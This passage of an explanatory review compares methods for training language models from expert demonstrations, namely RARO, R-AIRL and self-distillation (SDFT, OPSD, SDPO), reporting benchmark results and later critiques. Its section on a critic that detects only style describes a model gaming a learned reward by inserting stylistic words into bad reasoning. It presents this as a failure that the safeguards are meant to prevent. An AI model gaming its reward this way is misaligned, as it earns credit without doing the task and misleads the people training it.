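Cai and colleagues tested RARO with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on a version of Countdown in which the player must make 24 from four whole numbers. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers, and the researchers discarded puzzles it could not solve.

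| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers with reasoning that the model wrote | 12.5% |
| DPO, expert's answer preferred to the model's, best of three rounds | 40.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% |
| RARO | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% |

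This is the closest direct test of the critics' claim, because it compares several sources of training data on a task that the model could barely do. The critics were right to doubt the reasoning that the model wrote for itself. Even when it could see the expert's answer, it explained the puzzles so badly that adding its explanations cut accuracy from 40.7% to 12.5%. But training with a verifier, which also used the model's own text, gave the best result. The model didn't need to be good at Countdown to learn from its own attempts, provided that a reliable check separated the good attempts from the bad.

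RARO came within 3.3 points of that result without a verifier. GPT-5 had to be good at the puzzles, but its answers did not show how to find a solution. The trained model developed its own search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 failed expressions before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Its comments on the failures were unreliable (it called 50 "too low"), but it recognised 24 when an expression produced it.

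RARO needs many reasoning tokens for its search. It reached only 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, but 61.3% with 4,096. The supervised fine-tuned model scored 40.7% whatever the limit.

The DPO comparison resembles SPIN and DITTO because it trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own attempt. It did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell to about 32% in the second and third rounds. A wrong expression can look almost the same as a right one, so learning to prefer the right one may teach a model very little about how to search. For a personal email, by contrast, the model has to learn the wording that distinguishes the demonstration from its own attempt.

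#### When checking is harder

Countdown suits RARO because the critic can check an expression with simple arithmetic. The expert answers come from GPT-5 and are always right, so if the model's expression doesn't make 24, the critic can tell which answer is the expert's. The critic can therefore act as a verifier. Cai and colleagues also used DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem.

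| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With self-written reasoning | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 32.3% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the verifier's gain on Countdown but only about 55–60% of it on DeepMath. Adding self-written reasoning to the expert's answers again lowered the smaller models' accuracy, but it raised the 7B model's accuracy by six points over the answers alone. This somewhat supports the view that a model must be fairly good at a task before it can write useful data for it. However, the results didn't improve steadily with size, since the 3B model lost more accuracy than the 1.5B model.

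The critic remains useful after training. When it compared 16 of the 7B model's answers in a knockout tournament, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The policy wrote both answers in every match, so the critic must have learned something about quality as well as how to recognize expert answers.

Poetry is closer to the email task because no program can check a poem. The researchers collected about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a short request to fit each one. They then asked GPT-5 whether a model's poem was better than the original. The 7B model won 1.2% of these comparisons before training, 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 25.0% after RARO. Smaller models gained less from RARO, reaching 7.8% at 1.5B and 17.2% at 3B. The rewards also fluctuated during training, which the researchers compare to the instability of adversarial image generators.

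The poems came from many writers, and GPT-5 judged their literary quality and fit with the request, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method imitates one person. With only seven emails, the critic could probably memorise them all and identify the expert every time. The policy would then get no reward for any draft and learn nothing.

#### What keeps the contest going

Cai and colleagues removed parts of RARO one at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath. Normally, half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of earlier answers. Without this store, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than supervised fine-tuning. The policy cycled through kinds of answers that the critic misjudged, returning to old ones that the critic no longer recognized.

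When the critic did not reason before its verdict, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time instead of a pair, 38.6% when it could not declare a tie, and 39.4% when the two roles used separate models. RARO thus depends on the model's ability to reason about two answers, which is a considerable skill.

The researchers used only models that could already follow instructions, so that they could study reasoning rather than language understanding. The results therefore don't show whether RARO could work on a base model. Larger models didn't always do better. On Countdown, the 3B model scored 49.7% with RARO and 53.5% with a verifier, both lower than the 1.5B model's scores. RARO also takes more training steps than using a verifier, because the critic needs training before its rewards become useful.

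### A critic that detects only style

If the expert often writes "therefore" and the model never does, a critic can identify the expert's text by that word alone, whatever the quality of the argument. The model can then get a high reward by adding "therefore" to bad reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method designed to prevent this. R-AIRL learns from demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, and its critic is a separate model that can score the reasoning token by token.

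The researchers label the expert's reasoning good, along with any of the model's reasoning that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples include the model's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added, such as a wrong sign or number. Since both groups contain text in both styles, style alone doesn't separate them, as it could if all the expert's text were labeled good and all the model's text bad.

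They tested these safeguards by training Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K. With neither safeguard, the model got 31% of the problems right. Counting matching answers as good raised this to 56%. Adding damaged copies improved accuracy little further, but it increased the critic's advantage over a random choice among 16 answers from 8 points to as much as 18. With both safeguards, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

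R-AIRL did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was large on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. On medical and general science questions, its advantages were within the margins of error. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations. The medical set had about 7,000 training questions, so R-AIRL needs fewer demonstrations than RARO used, but still a thousand times as many as DITTO.

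Fanconi and colleagues' method compares the model's final answer with a correct expert answer, which is what a verifier does, so their description of it as free of external verifiers is true only in a narrow sense. The comparison also accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

Neither safeguard is easy to apply to personal emails, which have no final answer to match. With emails, the critic should recognise style. The greater risk is that it would learn to tell people from machines instead of one person from others, as may have happened in the experiments with book reviews.

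### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, has no critic and relies on in-context learning instead. The teacher receives a request $x$ together with a demonstration $c$ of how to answer it, and an instruction to give an answer of its own. The student is the same model with only the request. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's at every token. In its basic form, the method minimises

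$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big),$$

which is the log-probability that the student gives a response minus the log-probability that the teacher gives it, averaged over the student's own responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher fell behind the student, while a teacher identical to the current student made training unstable.

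SDFT is on-policy distillation without a separate, stronger teacher. On tool use, training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's responses worked better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than SDFT.

#### The in-context assumption

The group also interprets SDFT as inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves approximately like the ideal next policy, the one that earns the highest reward without moving too far from the current model:

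$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\approx\pi(y\mid x,c).$$

The implied reward, up to scale, is then $\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. If the demonstration makes a response 20 times more likely, its reward is about 3. Training therefore rewards the responses that the demonstration makes more likely under the model, and if the model generalizes wrongly from the demonstration, training will reward the wrong things.

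Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on requests that call for a particular software tool. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning did (1.26).

Each demonstration answered the same request that the teacher had to answer, so the perfect score shows only that the model can use an answer it is given, which is much easier than finding one. The researchers read 50 examples of the teacher's reasoning and judged all of them sound, so the teacher wasn't merely copying. How much the student learns matters more, and that depends heavily on the model.

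#### Larger models learn more

On university-level chemistry questions with demonstrations by GPT-4o, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning for Qwen2.5 3B, but four points better for the 7B model and seven points better for the 14B model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the 3B result to the small model's in-context learning, which is too weak to make it a useful teacher. The trend comes from only three models of one family on one task, but it is consistent with the method's reliance on in-context learning.

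A weak model may learn more from a demonstration by imitating it directly than by being given it in a prompt. In the DITTO tests, supervised fine-tuning worked much better for Mistral 7B than putting the demonstrations in its prompt. SDFT uses the prompted model as its teacher, so it would probably have been a poor choice for Mistral 7B. The comparison is approximate, because DITTO's prompts showed the author's texts on other topics, whereas SDFT's teacher is given an answer to the same request.

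SDFT is also poorly suited to large changes in how a model writes. The researchers found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first. RARO could make that change because it rewards whatever reasoning leads to expert-like answers, whereas SDFT's teacher is the same model and still tends to answer directly.

Those habits help when a model already reasons well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning made it write less and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and kept most of the length of its reasoning.

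#### New facts and new answers

The group also tested whether SDFT could teach a model facts it had never seen. They had GPT-5 write questions and answers about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The teacher saw both the article and an answer. The table gives the share of direct questions answered correctly in every detail and the accuracy on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

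| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% |
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Untrained, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The student wrote every response it trained on, yet it learned facts that it could not have known. Those facts came from the article, an outside signal that reached the student through the teacher's probabilities, so the result is consistent with the data processing inequality. It shows that a model can learn from its own responses even if it couldn't answer any of the questions beforehand, as long as it can read and use the source.

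On the skill-learning tasks, SDFT also raised pass@k at every value of k tested, up to 128 attempts. After RLVR, the advantage over the base model usually disappears when both models have many attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues take this difference as evidence that SDFT teaches new skills rather than just making existing answers more likely. This is plausible, because an expert's answer can contain something the model would practically never produce.

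The method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student also picks up some of the teacher's odd phrases, such as "Based on the text", though it has no text to refer to. The researchers mostly prevented this by ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training.

### How much the demonstration contributes

Other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. In OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), the teacher receives a reference solution. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), it receives a successful attempt by the same model and, where available, feedback such as error messages. Much of the later criticism concerns these two methods, so it applies only partly to SDFT.

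Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the original SDPO study had trained and tested models on the same programming problems. They separated the training and test problems and trained three models for 200 steps. On new problems, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

They also found that OPSD's teacher gave similar probabilities with and without the reference solution. Most of the gain came from the teacher using Qwen3's thinking mode while the student did not. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) likewise attributes much of the signal to the teacher's prompt rather than to the solution in it. In that study, a 4B Qwen model could learn from an expert's wrong solutions as well as correct ones. The wrong solutions were for problems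 the expert had solved on another attempt, so they were probably near misses.

Adhinarta and colleagues then tested the in-context assumption indirectly. They proved that a teacher identical to the ideal policy would move the student in the direction that raises the student's expected reward fastest. In Qwen3 models, the updates from OPSD and SDPO followed this direction less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it. So even if a teacher answers correctly, its token-by-token corrections may not help a student that has to work without the solution.

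*VISTA* (2026) gives examples of such bad advice. Sometimes the teacher favored beginning with "reference solution said", which is useless to a student that has no reference solution. At other times, it gave a very low probability to a sensible next step. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) adds that the training can suppress expressions of uncertainty, which may leave a model confidently wrong.

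*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and 32B on mathematics and programming. SDFT did worse there than a method whose teacher is shown one of the model's own successful attempts instead of an expert's solution. The paper's explanation is that an expert's solution doesn't begin the same way as the student's failed attempt, so it gives the teacher little help in repairing that attempt.

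If demonstrations contribute so little in mathematics, these methods may mainly bring out reasoning that the model could already do with another prompt. This cannot explain the experiment with new facts, which the model could learn only from the articles and answers. A model can use a fact in any response that needs it, but a finished solution may be of little use once the model has started solving the problem a different way.

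#### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also recommend SDFT because it preserves what a model already knows. When they trained one model on three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills under SDFT, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. They attribute this difference to SDFT's use of the model's own responses.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, doubt that this is enough. They trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Its accuracy in mathematics first rose to 56.4%, higher than with GRPO, but ended at 34.4%. In tool use it finished at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. The accuracy of another version, whose teacher changed faster, fell to nearly zero after the third task. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

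Wang and colleagues argue that correcting every token also reinforces the teacher's mistakes at every token, and that these mistakes return to the teacher when it is updated from the student. In training on mathematics, updating the teacher only every ten steps gave much better results than updating it continuously. They did not test SDFT, which also updates its teacher from the student but uses demonstrations from outside this loop.

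#### Where the demonstrations come from

The source of the demonstrations may explain other differences between studies. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) examines a version in which the teacher sees the model's own correct answers. Training made the model's answers less varied, whereas SDFT improved pass@k. One likely reason is that a model's own correct answers contain only solutions it can already find.

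Such methods also make training depend on the model's initial ability again. According to *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO deteriorates when the model seldom succeeds, because the teacher then has only failures to use. A demonstration from a person or a stronger model is available even if the student never succeeds, but it may not be enough for long tasks. In *Skill-SD* (2026), self-distillation without rewards reached only 22.8% on AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps, and 21.9% on the puzzle game Sokoban. Every version that also used rewards did far better.
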